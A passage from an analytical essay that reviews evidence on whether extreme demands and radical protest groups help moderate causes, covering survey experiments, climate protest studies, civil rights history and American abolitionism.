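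The survey also presents the policies as alternatives. In the exercise, someone who picks $12 gets $12, and no opponent warns that it is the first step to $20. Respondents therefore had little reason to suspect a slippery slope, so the findings about contrast can be correct even if Wilkinson is right about what happens once opponents start talking. Showing some respondents an extreme policy at each end covers one possible response from the other side, but not the more damaging one, a warning about the slippery slope.

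Respondents also judged the policies without party labels or media coverage. Hertz (2021) found that the positions of both parties' leaders affected what minimum wage partisans preferred, but not how much they wanted to spend on national security or infrastructure. He suggests that most people can compare a wage with their own pay, but find billions and trillions hard to picture. If so, contrast may also be weaker for a $30 trillion health plan than for a $20 wage. *Winning votes and changing minds* found that the speaker mattered too, as populist arguments changed voters' views on issues only when they came from a candidate the voters were already inclined to support.

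Making an extreme demand may reduce support for whoever makes it. In experiments with about 2,000 people each in the United States and Israel, *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* found that being extreme reduced a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average, and that voters punished their own party's candidates too. A party that has one of its own candidates make the demand could lose more from this penalty than its moderates gain from the contrast. An outside group is better placed to make the demand because it has no seats to lose.

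Simonovits measured reactions within a single survey, when the extreme policy was still fresh in people's minds. A campaign needs the effect to last for months, or has to keep repeating the demand while opponents answer it. His main measure also compared two moderate policies with each other, whereas a reform usually has to beat the status quo. Surveys measure that choice poorly. Morris (2021) describes a study of polls on hundreds of state ballot initiatives, which found that the polls consistently underestimated support for the status quo.

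## Radical groups beside moderate ones: civil rights and climate protest

Participants in Simonovits's experiments read about extreme policies in a survey. In public life, such policies usually come from groups, which may also be blocking roads. Sociologists study how a movement's radical groups change support for its moderate ones, which they call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if support rises and negative if it falls.

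Jo Freeman, a political scientist, wrote in 1975 of a "radical flank" in the American women's movement, beside which other feminists could look respectable. According to Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Freeman also thought that lesbian and socialist feminists gave reform organisations more bargaining power by demanding more than the mainstream would. Looking respectable by contrast is a different effect from gaining bargaining power, but much of the later research conflates them.

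### Donations to civil rights groups

In the 1980s the sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect and tried to measure it using data on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. This income included gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists the organisations in Haines's order, from moderate to radical. The National Urban League and the NAACP, which worked largely through the courts, are at the moderate end, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) are at the radical end.

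White donors gave moderate civil rights groups more money as radicals became prominent, which is evidence against the view that radicals discredit moderates. According to the summary of the figures in Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), outside funding grew to roughly five to seven times its earlier level around the peak of direct action in the early 1960s, mostly because of white elites. Moderate groups received the larger share of the new money, and the income of SNCC and CORE fell after 1965. Haines concluded that radicals had increased the moderates' funding, and that the supposed white backlash against the moderates had not happened, at least among donors.

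The data are poor. Morgan points out that Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of the data on outside income. The Black Muslims and the Black Panthers are also important to Haines's argument, but neither is among the seven organisations in his data.

Even better accounts would not show whether radical groups brought moderate ones more money, because timing does not prove cause. In December 1962 about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, and by the middle of 1963, 48% did. People who had just begun to care about civil rights would probably have sent money to the NAACP because it was famous, even without SNCC to compare it with.

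The radicals of the early 1960s were radical in their tactics but not in their goals. The Freedom Riders of 1961 outraged many people by travelling through the segregated South in racially mixed groups, but they wanted integration, as the NAACP did. SNCC and CORE took up Black Power, a more radical agenda, in 1966. By then their income was falling, and some of their donors may have switched to moderate groups. That would have raised the NAACP's income even if nobody's opinion of it had improved.

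The Ford Foundation made its biggest civil rights grants of the late 1960s to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes a programme officer who said that the foundation favoured "rational" action. Presumably it considered some other groups irrational, which is slight evidence for Haines's account. But the foundation also liked to fund education and legal work, so it might have chosen the same two organisations anyway.

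### How unrest can win a concession without changing anyone's mind

Haines's second argument concerned two laws that Congress passed during a racial crisis. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 both gave the moderate organisations things they had long asked for. He inferred that officials who faced radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones, though they may have found these no more attractive than before.

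Suppose again that policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100. A decision-maker's ideal is 40, the status quo is 20 and the moderates propose a reform at 65. The status quo is 20 points from her ideal and the reform is 25 points away, so she refuses the reform. Then strikes, riots or blocked roads make refusing worse, by the equivalent of another 10 points. Keeping the status quo is now as bad for her as a policy 30 points from her ideal, so she accepts the reform, although her opinion of it hasn't changed.

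In the earlier health care example, a centrist gave ground because she feared that radicals would win power and pass their own policy. Here radicals can have the same effect without any prospect of winning power, as long as ignoring them has serious consequences.

The bargain can fail in several ways. If the unrest continues after the reform, it adds 10 to her loss under both options and she goes back to refusing, so someone has to be able to stop the unrest in return for the reform. She may also have another way to end it. If the police can do so at a loss to her of 3, her total loss from refusing is only 23, and she sends the police. Or the unrest may change what she wants, or what her voters want. If her ideal falls from 40 to 35, her loss is 25 from refusing, even with the unrest, and 30 from the reform. She refuses the reform if her ideal falls by more than 2.5 points.

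John F. Kennedy's decision in 1963 to seek a major civil rights law may be an example of this kind of bargaining. Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, treat it as a key turning point after a "timid and gradualist approach", and say that the movement's influence on it is widely taken for granted. In his televised address that June, Kennedy called civil rights a moral issue and warned that street protests threatened violence. The moral appeal suggests that the movement had persuaded him, and the warning suggests that it had made refusing riskier, but neither relies much on a contrast with more radical demands.

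### Separating what radicals want from what they do

Simpson and colleagues avoided the problem of timing by choosing at random who would read about radicals. Their two online experiments had 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group's agenda, tactics or both varied between participants, and the second was always the same moderate group.

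In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better farm conditions or an end to all use of animals. In the climate experiment, it wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

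Radical tactics by the first group slightly increased support for the moderate one. In the animal rights experiment, average support on a seven-point scale was 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about peaceful ones. In the climate experiment, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 on a hundred-point scale. Both gaps are about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. If you picked one person at random from each side of the climate comparison, the one who had read about stone-throwing would be more supportive about 54% of the time.

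A radical agenda did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment. In the first, it led people to identify slightly more with the moderate group, and in the second it did not change how they saw the moderates. People had clearly noticed the agenda. The radical animal rights group's demand to end all use of animals lowered its support by nearly two points on the seven-point scale, about twice as much as its tactics did.

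Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from a group's actions than from its mission statement, which the group writes to make itself look good. The result is awkward for anyone who hopes to move the Overton window by making extreme demands, because what helped here was property damage.

The design also makes participants more likely to contrast the two groups, as the paper acknowledges. They read about the groups in quick succession, and no opponent told them that both were really the same. With more time in between, they might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones, and held it against the moderates. The experiments also compare a moderate group alongside a violent one only with a moderate group alongside a peaceful one. No participants read about a moderate group alone, and such a group might do just as well as one alongside a violent group.

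### Experiments that disagree

The largest experiment found no such benefit for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a survey experiment with 8,001 French citizens, compared a control group with people who were given a description of a peaceful march, an occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

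The sample represented the French population and was nearly three times as large as that of Simpson and colleagues. If the researchers divided people evenly among the five conditions, each had about 1,600, enough that they were unlikely to miss a gain of a seventh of a standard deviation. French people may react differently from Americans, but the American result now seems to occur in some settings and not in others.

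Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles about a protest movement that was nonviolent, violent or a mixture of the two. The first experiment, with 485 participants, concerned a British university that was cutting its sustainable catering, and the radicals increased support for the moderates. The second, with 455 participants, concerned fracking in the United States, and the mixture's only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics, so the reaction was not confined to opponents.

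What the moderates say about the radicals may explain some of the variation. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, the presence of a radical group increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. People then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

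Chenoweth and Schock cite similar examples from real movements. In a study of the Texas women's movement, moderates publicly distanced themselves from radicals, which got them a hearing from politicians. In research on the American anti-abortion movement, moderate organisations could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric but had to disown any violence. The moderates seem to gain by denouncing their radical fringe, which conflicts with Beautiful Trouble's advice to amplify it. Groups that denounce each other may also find it difficult to work together later.

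The loss of support for climate policy in France is more worrying for activists than the missing flank effect, since the policy is what they want. Other experiments have not found this loss. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave 1,698 people in Germany a report of a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. When the protesters stood in a park, readers rated their action at 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 11. When they blocked the street, the rating fell to 5.9, and to 5.6 if a driver also attacked them. Support for their demands was the same in all three versions, as were feelings about the more moderate group Fridays for Future and willingness to vote for each party.

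This result offers only limited reassurance, because 23% of the people who read about the protest in the park later said that the activists had blocked a street. Germans had also seen months of news about activists gluing themselves to roads, so one more article was unlikely to have much effect. The participants were volunteers who leaned to the left.

In a study of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, extreme protests likewise lowered support for the activists. Among the British adults, who answered more detailed questions, the protests also raised concern about climate change and intentions to act on it, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The French sample is larger and more representative than either of these, so the possible loss of support for policy should be taken seriously, though it is unclear how often this happens.

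All the flank experiments also make people think about two groups, or a divided movement, at once. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, observe that people may often read about one protest at a time, with no moderate group to contrast it with. They gave 1,907 British participants a single report, then asked whether they would donate part of the money they had just earned to a climate charity. When the report was neutral in tone, exploratory analysis linked radical tactics to lower donations, because people found them less acceptable and less effective.

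### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

A protest in November 2022 allowed a test outside the laboratory. Just Stop Oil, a British group that demands an end to new oil and gas projects, told researchers in advance that it would disrupt the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, had YouGov survey a nationally representative panel on 4 November, before the protest ran from 7 to 11 November. YouGov surveyed the same people again between 14 and 21 November, and 1,415 of them responded.

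Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown, the more their support for Friends of the Earth tended to have grown. Social Change Lab called this a clear positive radical flank effect. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Simpson also worked on the earlier experiments, so this study does not independently confirm them.

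The link between knowing more about Just Stop Oil and supporting Friends of the Earth may not be causal. Every part of Britain heard about the protest, so there was no comparison group. COP27, the United Nations climate conference, ran from 6 to 18 November and put climate change in the news for most of the same fortnight. Somebody who followed that news closely would have learned more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons.

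Social Change Lab replies that a general effect of the conference should also have raised support for climate policy, but growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated only with support for Friends of the Earth. This is a fair point, but people who noticed the protest may still have differed in other ways from people who did not. The survey may also have contributed to the result, because its questions covered the radical and moderate groups together and so prompted a comparison that few people would have made on their own.

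Even taken at face value, the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth explains only about a third of the rise in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support, which accounts for a rise of about 0.02 points. Average support rose by 0.06 points, so the other two-thirds must have come from something else.

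Friends of the Earth evidently gained admirers, but Just Stop Oil does not seem to have increased support for climate policies. The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* asked whether the government should stop exploring for new fossil fuels, stop granting licences for oil and gas production, and pay for a national programme of home insulation. Average support for such policies rose during the fortnight, but it did not rise more among the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most. If anything, it rose slightly less among them, though the difference could be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation. As people became more aware of Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more supportive of climate policy, while those who did not tended to become less supportive.

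### When protesters use violence

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States and voting in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties further away. In overwhelmingly white counties, the Democratic share of the vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points where the protests were nonviolent, and fell by between 2.2 and 5.4 points, depending on the statistical model, where protesters used violence.

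Places that had violent protests may have been turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violence itself. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests followed, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, and a wet day in April should not otherwise affect how anyone votes in November. Counties with more rain that week had less unrest nearby and later gave the Democrats more votes. Wasow estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when most of the unrest was over, was not related to the vote in this way.

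Direct comparisons for the same month gave a much smaller loss, of 1.6 to 1.8 points. These lower figures are probably safer, because rain falls on whole regions at once and the weather method therefore has fewer independent cases than the number of counties suggests. Even a loss this small could have mattered. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April unrest, assuming that it had lost the Democrats about two points in the affected counties. Their candidate, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs. The simulation moves every recovered vote from Nixon to Humphrey and leaves out anything else that might have changed had King lived, so the 75% is more a measure of how close the election was than a forecast.

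Wasow attributes the difference between the two kinds of protest mainly to the press. Nonviolent protests led to front-page headlines about civil rights, while violent ones led to headlines about riots. Coverage helped the movement most when the police attacked peaceful marchers. Its leaders chose Birmingham and Selma in Alabama partly because they expected the local police to lose their tempers. Disruption there won attention and sympathy, and the movement did not need a radical group to make a moderate one look good.

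His findings are compatible with Haines's because they studied different groups. Wealthy white donors could have been giving more to the NAACP in the same years that white voters in Ohio and New Jersey moved towards a candidate who promised law and order. A movement that judged its progress only by donations would have missed the change among voters. Unrest can make a reform harder to refuse and also move the deciding voters away from it. The Civil Rights Act of April 1968 shows signs of both effects, since it banned discrimination in housing and also contained an anti-riot provision that conservatives had wanted.

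Ryan Enos, another political scientist, told the writer Daniela Blei that people should be cautious about drawing lessons from the 1960s, because racial tension was near its peak for the century and the destruction was far greater than in recent protests. Enos and two colleagues also found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot had the opposite effect, mobilising some voters and increasing support for certain measures to fund education.

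The broadest comparison covers 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth and Schock included only campaigns to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. All of these aims are radical, so the comparison tests only the role of violence. Of the 48 campaigns that had an armed group operating in the same country at the same time, 22 (46%) succeeded. Of the 58 without one, 35 (60%) succeeded.

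With so few campaigns, this difference could be due to chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 4, which makes it unlikely that armed radicals usually help. Campaigns did worse when the armed group came from inside the movement (41%) than when it was separate (53%), but neither kind had a clear effect after the analysis adjusted for other differences between campaigns.

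Campaigns with armed flanks were also smaller, with about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others in countries of equal population. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so violence may hurt a campaign by discouraging ordinary people from joining. But some radicals may also take up arms because too few people joined. A near-zero average can also combine large effects in both directions. Chenoweth and Schock think that armed groups clearly hurt the movements in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa in the 1950s, and both helped and hurt the ones that later succeeded in the Philippines and South Africa. They conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often win despite violent flanks but seldom because of them.

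### Why an extreme policy helped in one set of experiments and not in the other

Simonovits found that an extreme policy made people prefer the moderate policy next to it, but Simpson and colleagues found that a radical agenda did not help the moderate group next to it. Whether making extreme demands is a good strategy depends heavily on which result is the better guide.

The two are closer than they look. This table shows average support for the moderate group in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, by the other group's demands and behaviour.

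| Experiment and agenda of the other group | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, moderate agenda (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights, radical agenda (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate, moderate agenda (0 to 100) | 68.44 | 73.52 |
| Climate, radical agenda (0 to 100) | 70.19 | 72.80 |

Simonovits tested extreme policies without any tactics, so the peaceful column is the fair comparison. There, support for the moderates was higher when the other group had a radical agenda, by 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.75 in the other. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but they go in the direction Simonovits would predict, and the first is almost as large as the overall effect of radical tactics. When the other group damaged property, a radical agenda did not raise support for the moderates.

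The radical agendas also changed participants' ratings less than the radical tactics did. On the first experiment's seven-point scale, a radical agenda raised the rating of how radical the first group's aims were by 2.3 points, while radical tactics raised the rating of its methods by 3.3. On the second experiment's hundred-point scale, the increases were 26 and 46 points. If the contrast effect grows in proportion to these increases, a radical agenda should have raised support for the moderates by about 0.17 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second. The actual average increases were about 0.03 and 0.5, with margins of error of roughly 0.2 and 2.7, so an effect of the expected size fits the data about as well as no effect.

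The true effect might also be smaller for groups than for policies because the moderate groups asked for very little. One wanted to raise awareness of cruelty on farms, and the other wanted to educate people about global warming and help communities prepare for it. Participants rated these agendas close to the bottom of the radicalism scale whatever else they had read, so under the range principle the agendas had little room to look milder, and much less than a $15 minimum wage has.

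Supporting a group also differs from judging a policy. Simpson and colleagues found that support for a group depended on whether people identified with its activists, and reading about stone-throwers may well make someone feel closer to peaceful marchers without changing their mind about any law. Simonovits's respondents ranked two moderate policies, so a slight change in how centrist each looked could reverse the order. He also compared having an extreme option with having none, whereas Simpson and colleagues always included a second group.

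The evidence that extreme demands help moderate policies comes from surveys in which nobody is campaigning. When studies include campaigners, the campaigners' behaviour seems to matter more than their demands, and it sometimes reduces support for the cause. An experiment could test whether an extreme demand still helps when people are campaigning for it. It could show half the participants a peaceful group that wants a $50 minimum wage, show the other half no such group, and ask everyone to choose between $15 and the current $7.25.

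## American abolitionists and the end of slavery

The campaign against American slavery is a longer test of extreme demands than any experiment. In January 1831 William Lloyd Garrison began publishing The Liberator, a Boston newspaper that demanded the immediate abolition of slavery, and hardly anyone in power agreed with him. In December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment wrote abolition into the Constitution. Few extreme demands have been met so completely, so defenders of such demands often cite this one. But the party that won power in 1860 had asked for much less, and it abolished slavery only during a war that killed around 700,000 soldiers.

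### What Garrison asked for

In 1831 respectable opponents of slavery favoured gradual emancipation, colonisation or both. Gradual emancipation had precedents in the North. *Eighty-Eight Years*, in Reviews in History, gives an older account in which the Northern states had largely completed abolition by 1804. However, many of their laws freed only children born after a certain date, and only once they had grown up. New Jersey passed its law in 1804 and still had 18 people in bondage in 1860. Colonisation meant resettling Black Americans in Africa. The American Colonization Society sent fewer than 15,000 people to Liberia in its first fifty years, while the enslaved population grew by nearly 50,000 a year in the 1830s.

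Hummel explains in *William the Liberator* that Garrison's circle wanted immediate freedom for all slaves, no compensation for slaveholders, and full political rights for Black people in both North and South. By the mid-1840s Garrison had decided that the Constitution protected slavery, so he refused to vote under it and called on the free states to leave the Union. Most other abolitionists also wanted immediate emancipation but rejected his views on the Constitution and the Union. This difference matters in arguments about whether he harmed the cause.

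Immediate emancipation remained unpopular. In an essay excerpted in History News Network's *Was Abolitionism a Failure?*, the historian Jon Grinspan calls the movement before the Civil War "a flop". The abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* had a circulation of under 3,000 in 1860, in a country of 31 million.

### The reaction of the 1830s

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, which Garrison had helped found two years earlier, set out to post 175,000 antislavery items to the South, hoping to appeal to slaveholders' consciences. A crowd in Charleston burned some of the mail, and postmasters elsewhere confiscated it. *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003) reports that several Southern communities offered $50,000 for Arthur Tappan, a New York merchant who financed the Society, dead or alive. President Andrew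 Jackson asked Congress to ban such mailings to the slave states. Some Northern politicians objected that this would violate freedom of speech, and in 1836 Congress, apparently by accident, made it an offence to delay the mail (*Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy*). The abolitionists gave up the mail campaign anyway.

Northern mobs also attacked abolitionists. A Boston mob dragged Garrison through the streets on a rope in 1835, and a mob in Illinois killed the antislavery editor Elijah Lovejoy in 1837. That year Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called slavery "a positive good". An earlier generation of Southern politicians had more often called it a necessary evil.

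Cotton profits probably explain at least as much of this apparent backlash as abolitionist provocation does. Critics blamed the abolitionists for ending the South's own discussion of emancipation, but the timing doesn't quite fit. Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation in January 1832, after Nat Turner's slave rebellion there, and voted 73 to 58 against acting, before the Anti-Slavery Society existed. Growing cotton profits also gave slaveholders a reason to defend slavery more confidently. The lower South depended most on cotton, and in 1850, according to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, its congressmen were the most likely to call slavery a positive good, while many slaveholders from the border states still thought it a necessary evil.

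### How the gag rule made allies for the abolitionists

In late 1835 the Society began sending petitions to Congress instead. Most asked it to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, where it clearly had the power to. The House of Representatives had usually sent controversial petitions to a committee, printed them and ignored them. On 26 May 1836 it voted 117 to 68 to set aside all petitions about slavery without printing or discussing them. Vice President Martin Van Buren, soon to be president, backed this "gag rule" to hold Northern and Southern Democrats together.

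The gag rule on antislavery petitions gave the abolitionists a much better issue. Jenkins and Stewart argue that most white Northerners had little sympathy for enslaved people, but could now see that protecting slavery meant limiting their own rights. Within a few years the petitions grew from hundreds to thousands, and the Society grew from just over 400 local chapters in 1835 to more than 2,000 in 1840. The former president John Quincy Adams, now a congressman, kept trying to read petitions aloud. According to the National Archives, more Northern congressmen came to agree with him that stifling petitions was wrong, whatever one thought of slavery.

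In January 1840 the House went further and adopted a permanent rule against even receiving antislavery petitions, but only by 114 votes to 108. Northern Democrats' support for a gag had fallen from 82% in 1836 to 51%. It was down to 35% by 3 December 1844, when the House repealed the rule by 108 votes to 80.

Few congressmen changed their minds. Only ten of those who voted in 1844 had also voted on the original rule, and nine of the ten took the same side both times. New members changed the outcome. Northern Democrats who had joined since the previous Congress voted 51 to 21 for repeal, while those who had served in it voted 8 to 4 to keep the rule.

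Abolitionists had put slightly more pressure on the newcomers. The newcomers' districts had an average of 3.1 Society chapters, compared with 2.4 for the veterans, and 56% of the newcomers had faced a candidate from the abolitionist Liberty Party, compared with 43% of the veterans. These candidates rarely won more than 5% of the vote, but in 15 Northern races they took more votes than the margin between the two main parties. Places that were already turning against slavery would have had more abolitionists anyway, so the figures don't prove that the pressure caused the votes. Jenkins and Stewart's later version of the study, *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), nevertheless concludes that the rule backfired because its opponents successfully presented it as an attack on white Northerners' right to petition.

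The petitions helped because slaveholders responded with an extreme demand of their own, which alienated Northerners who had little objection to slavery in the South. This differs from the contrast effect. Two laws in the 1850s had a similar effect to the slaveholders' demand. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Northerners to help catch people who had escaped, and the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 opened land to slavery that Congress had closed to it in 1820. Police attacks on peaceful marchers later helped the civil rights movement in much the same way.

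### Asking for less and winning more votes

Garrison opposed running for office, partly because officeholders had to swear to uphold the Constitution. In 1840 the movement split, and some of his opponents formed the Liberty Party. The party won fewer votes that year than the two rival antislavery societies had members (The Brooklyn Rail, 2019). Its successors demanded less and did far better in elections.

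| Year | Party and candidate | Votes | Share | Main demand about slavery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty, James Birney | 7,000 | 0.3% | End all federal support for slavery |
| 1844 | Liberty, James Birney | 62,000 | 2.3% | End all federal support for slavery |
| 1848 | Free Soil, Martin Van Buren | 291,000 | 10.1% | Keep slavery out of the western territories |
| 1852 | Free Soil, John Hale | 155,000 | 4.9% | Keep slavery out of the territories and repeal the Fugitive Slave Act |
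| 1856 | Republican, John C. Frémont | 1.34 million | 33.1% | Keep slavery out of the territories |
| 1860 | Republican, Abraham Lincoln | 1.87 million | 39.8% | Keep slavery out of the territories |

Van Buren, the Free Soil candidate in 1848, had earlier backed the gag rule. Many who joined him in opposing slavery's expansion were not abolitionists, even cautious ones. The New York Review of Books essay notes that Northern Democrats who opposed expansion were often openly hostile to emancipation and mainly wanted the land for white settlers.

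The Liberty Party may have seriously harmed the abolitionist cause in 1844. In New York, its candidate, James Birney, won about 15,800 votes, and James Polk, a Democrat who wanted to annex Texas as a slave state, beat the Whig Henry Clay by about 5,100. If a third of Birney's voters there had chosen Clay and the rest had stayed at home, Clay would have won the state and the presidency. Clay was less eager for expansion than Polk, who fought Mexico and took a vast territory from it. But the quarrel over slavery in that territory led to the Free Soil Party, so the votes for Birney may also have helped the cause later.

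The historian Matt Karp, in *The Mass Politics of Antislavery* (2019), argues that the Republicans did not water down abolitionism. They told Northern voters that a tiny class of slaveholders ran the government, held down workers' wages and blocked free farms in the West. This gave millions of people a reason of their own to oppose slaveholders. The abolitionist Henry Wright complained that the party cared only about whether the North would be enslaved. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the most influential Black abolitionist, kept changing his mind about whether to support the Republicans. In early 1856 he backed the small Radical Abolitionist party, writing that principles were "more precious than numbers", but by August he had endorsed the Republican candidate, John C. Frémont.

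### The exchange on Bryan Caplan's site

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who favours open borders, has cited the abolitionists to defend demanding open borders. Writing on Econlib (2013), he argued that moderates are better at bargaining with people whose preferences are fixed, while abolitionists are better at changing people's preferences. He thought the two achieve more together than either does alone. He also accepted the contrast argument, but added that uncivil extremists can damage their cause.

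In 2026 Caplan published on his site *Why Politicians Should Stay Inside the Overton Window*, a reply by a political scientist using the pseudonym Chris Andrews. Caplan wrote in the introduction that he still did not think abolitionism had impeded the fight against slavery. Andrews grants that writers can widen what people find thinkable, but argues that politicians who go beyond what voters accept delay reform. Some writers may also do harm, in Andrews's view. Garrison gave slavery's defenders a straw man to use against milder restrictions by rejecting the Constitution and denouncing moderates. Lincoln won by proposing only to contain slavery, and the Republicans chose him partly because William Seward and Salmon Chase seemed too strongly antislavery to win.

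The election results support Andrews on what politicians should campaign for. No party that campaigned for immediate abolition came close to power, and in 1860 the Republicans needed states such as Pennsylvania and Indiana, which Frémont had lost. But the choice of Lincoln fits the contrast effect, since Seward's reputation as a radical may have made Lincoln look safe. Nobody polled voters in 1860, so we can't tell how many made the comparison.

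Two of Andrews's examples fit his argument less well. He presents Chase as staying close to the mainstream, but Chase spent most of the 1840s in the Liberty Party and helped to turn it into the Free Soil Party. Andrews also praises Douglass for keeping his moral stance within the political debate, but Douglass wanted immediate abolition as much as Garrison did. The two differed over whether the Constitution could be used against slavery and whether to work with politicians, so the comparison is stronger evidence against Garrison's rejection of politics than against his demand for immediate abolition.

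Slaveholders also had little need of Garrison to make moderate opponents look extreme. By the late 1840s Southern politicians were calling a ban on slavery in the new territories fanatical abolitionism, even though Northern majorities had supported such bans since 1784. Lincoln repeatedly promised to leave slavery alone in the Southern states, but Karp finds that these promises failed to reassure slaveholders. They had reason to worry, because Lincoln said in 1858 that containing slavery would put it on the course of "ultimate extinction". The New York Review of Books essay shows that he had backed many of the policies that historians attribute to the party's radicals, though he campaigned mainly on the one with the broadest appeal.

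By Wilkinson's slippery-slope argument, Lincoln's admission that his moderate reform was meant to lead to the end of slavery should have hurt him, because his opponents could quote it. It did hurt him among white Southerners. It hurt him less in the North, where most voters owned no slaves and had less to fear from slavery ending one day, and in 1860 the North had enough votes to elect a president on its own.

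### What would have happened without the abolitionists

In early 1861, after Lincoln's election and the secession of seven Southern states, two-thirds of both houses of Congress approved a constitutional amendment to permanently protect slavery in the states from federal interference. Lincoln said he had no objection to it. Four years later Congress passed the amendment that abolished slavery. The Overton window moved that far mainly because of the war, during which enslaved people escaped to Union lines in large numbers and nearly 200,000 Black men served in the Union's forces. According to another essay in The New York Review of Books, historians agree that Black people's own actions were decisive.

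Grinspan therefore gives the credit to militant secessionists, who started the war, and to Northern moderates, who decided that they had to free the slaves to win it. Kytle (2015), in *Give the Abolitionists a Break*, answers that abolitionists had provoked the secessionists through the mail campaign, the petitions, resistance to the Fugitive Slave Act, Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and John Brown's armed raid on Harpers Ferry in 1859. He thinks that radicals and moderates both helped to end slavery. His defence also implies, uncomfortably, that the abolitionists helped to cause the war by provoking secession.

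Britain seems to show that there was a peaceful alternative, though its law freeing enslaved people in the colonies was a compromise reached under radical pressure. British abolitionists had moved from demanding gradual abolition to demanding immediate abolition around 1830, and a large slave uprising in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 hastened the law. Passed by Parliament in 1833, it freed 800,000 people, but it paid slaveholders £20 million and required most of the people it freed to keep working for them for up to six years.

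The same bargain would have been much harder to make in the United States. The £20 million was about two-fifths of the British government's annual spending. By 1860 slaveholders valued the nearly four million people they held at over $3 billion, more than fifty times the federal government's annual revenue. Slaveholders also had far more political power than the West Indian planters. A constitutional amendment needs the support of three-quarters of the states, so the fifteen slave states acting together could have blocked one until the Union had sixty states, ten more than it has today.

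Republicans expected the states to abolish slavery one by one, starting in the border states. Lincoln tested the idea in 1861 by offering federal compensation to Delaware, which had only about 1,800 enslaved people, but his supporters there could not get the plan through the legislature. Since Delaware would not accept payment even during a war over slavery, Mississippi was unlikely to accept it in peacetime.

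### Weighing the war against a longer slavery

Whether the war was worse than peace depends on how long slavery would otherwise have lasted. If each of the 700,000 soldiers who died lost forty years of life, they lost 28 million years in total. If the number of enslaved people had stayed at four million, every extra year of slavery would have meant another four million years of bondage.

If slavery would have ended in 1870 without the war, the war spared people 20 million years of bondage. On these figures, the war caused a greater loss than it prevented unless a year in slavery is worse than losing a year of life. If slavery would have lasted until 1888, when Brazil became the last country in the New World to abolish it, the war spared people 92 million years of bondage. In that case, the war prevented a greater loss than it caused if a year in slavery is at least 30% as bad as losing a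 year of life. Lincoln guessed in 1858 that peaceful extinction would take at least a hundred years. If slavery would have lasted a hundred years more, the threshold falls to about 8%.

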